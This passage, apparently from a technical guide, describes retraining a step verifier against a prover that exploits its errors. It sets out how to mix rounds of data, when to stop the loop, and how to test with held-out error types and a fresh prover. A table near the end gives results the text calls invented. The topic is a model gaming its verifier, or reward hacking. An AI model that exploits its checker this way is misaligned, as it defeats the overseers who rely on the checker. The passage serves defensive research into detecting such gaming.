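All of them keep old examples. If the verifier trained only on the newest errors, it could forget the earlier ones, and the prover could return to an exploit that had stopped working. Kim and Lee's weights strongly favor recent data. With four rounds of data, the latest round makes up 53 percent of the mix and the first only 7 percent. Equal shares for each round seem safer for a step verifier, since old exploits remain easy for the prover to write. The mix should also include valid steps that the verifier wrongly rejected, or each round may make the verifier stricter.

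Updating the verifier every few training steps gives the prover less time to exploit any one error, but it requires automatic labels. With human labels, retraining practically has to happen in rounds, but there is then a fixed verifier to test at the end of each round. It also makes sense to restart the prover from its original weights every round, as Kirchner and colleagues do, because otherwise it starts the new round with behavior it learned by exploiting the old verifier.

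A round can end once random audits find too many invalid steps among those the verifier accepts, because further training would mostly produce more copies of the same exploit. The whole loop can end when a newly trained prover can no longer fool the verifier within a generous training budget. This is a better stopping point than the one Wallace and colleagues used, which was when accuracy on their validation data leveled off, because a verifier's accuracy can level off on familiar errors while the prover is still finding new ones. If the verifier starts rejecting too many valid steps before the loop reaches that point, the loop has failed and someone needs to change the labels or the model.

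### Testing whether the verifier learned validity

The verifier may learn to judge validity better, or it may only learn to reject the labeled errors while the prover shifts to errors that nobody has labeled. These outcomes can look the same during the retraining loop because, in both cases, the old exploits disappear, false accepts fall on the labeled data, and the prover's score recovers.

A test that separates the two needs error types the verifier never trained on, a prover that took no part in the loop, and labels from people who don't know where each step came from:

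1. Before the first round, sort known invalid steps by type, such as reversing an effect, ignoring a condition or comparing quantities wrongly. Keep two or three types out of all training data, including the machine-written examples.
2. After the last round, measure false accepts separately for the types used in training and the types held out. Measure acceptance of valid steps on the same topics too.
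3. Train a fresh prover against the final verifier, preferably one from a different model family, with at least as much training as the provers in the loop had. Train an identical copy against the original verifier.
4. Draw accepted steps at random from both fresh provers, before and after their training. Mix them together and have two people label each one without seeing its score or source. Let them describe errors that fit none of the known types.

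The copy of the prover trained against the original verifier is a necessary control. If it finds no exploits, the fresh prover's failure to find any against the new verifier is weak evidence that retraining helped.

Here are invented results for two retrained verifiers:

| Measure | Original verifier (%) | Verifier A (%) | Verifier B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accepts, error types used in training | 30 | 4 | 4 |
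| False accepts, error types held out | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| Valid steps accepted | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| Invalid share of accepted steps, before the fresh prover trains | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Invalid share of accepted steps, after it trains | 35 | 3 | 31 |

A has learned something that carries over to new errors, and the fresh prover gained little by looking for more. B has learned only the labeled types of error, and the fresh prover found the other types. This difference doesn't show in the first row, where A and B look equally good.

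Real results will often fall in between, as they did when Min and colleagues' repair fixed relative clauses but not passives. If the verifier improves on the held-out types but the fresh prover still finds exploits, the verifier has learned part of what it needs, and the new errors should go into another round of retraining. The next test then needs different held-out types, because whoever designs the training data already knows the old ones.

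A few hundred labels are enough to distinguish an invalid share of 3 percent from one of 31 percent, but to distinguish 5 percent from 10 percent reliably, people would have to label about 430 accepted steps from each prover. The result also applies only to provers about as capable as the fresh one, so a much stronger prover requires a new test.
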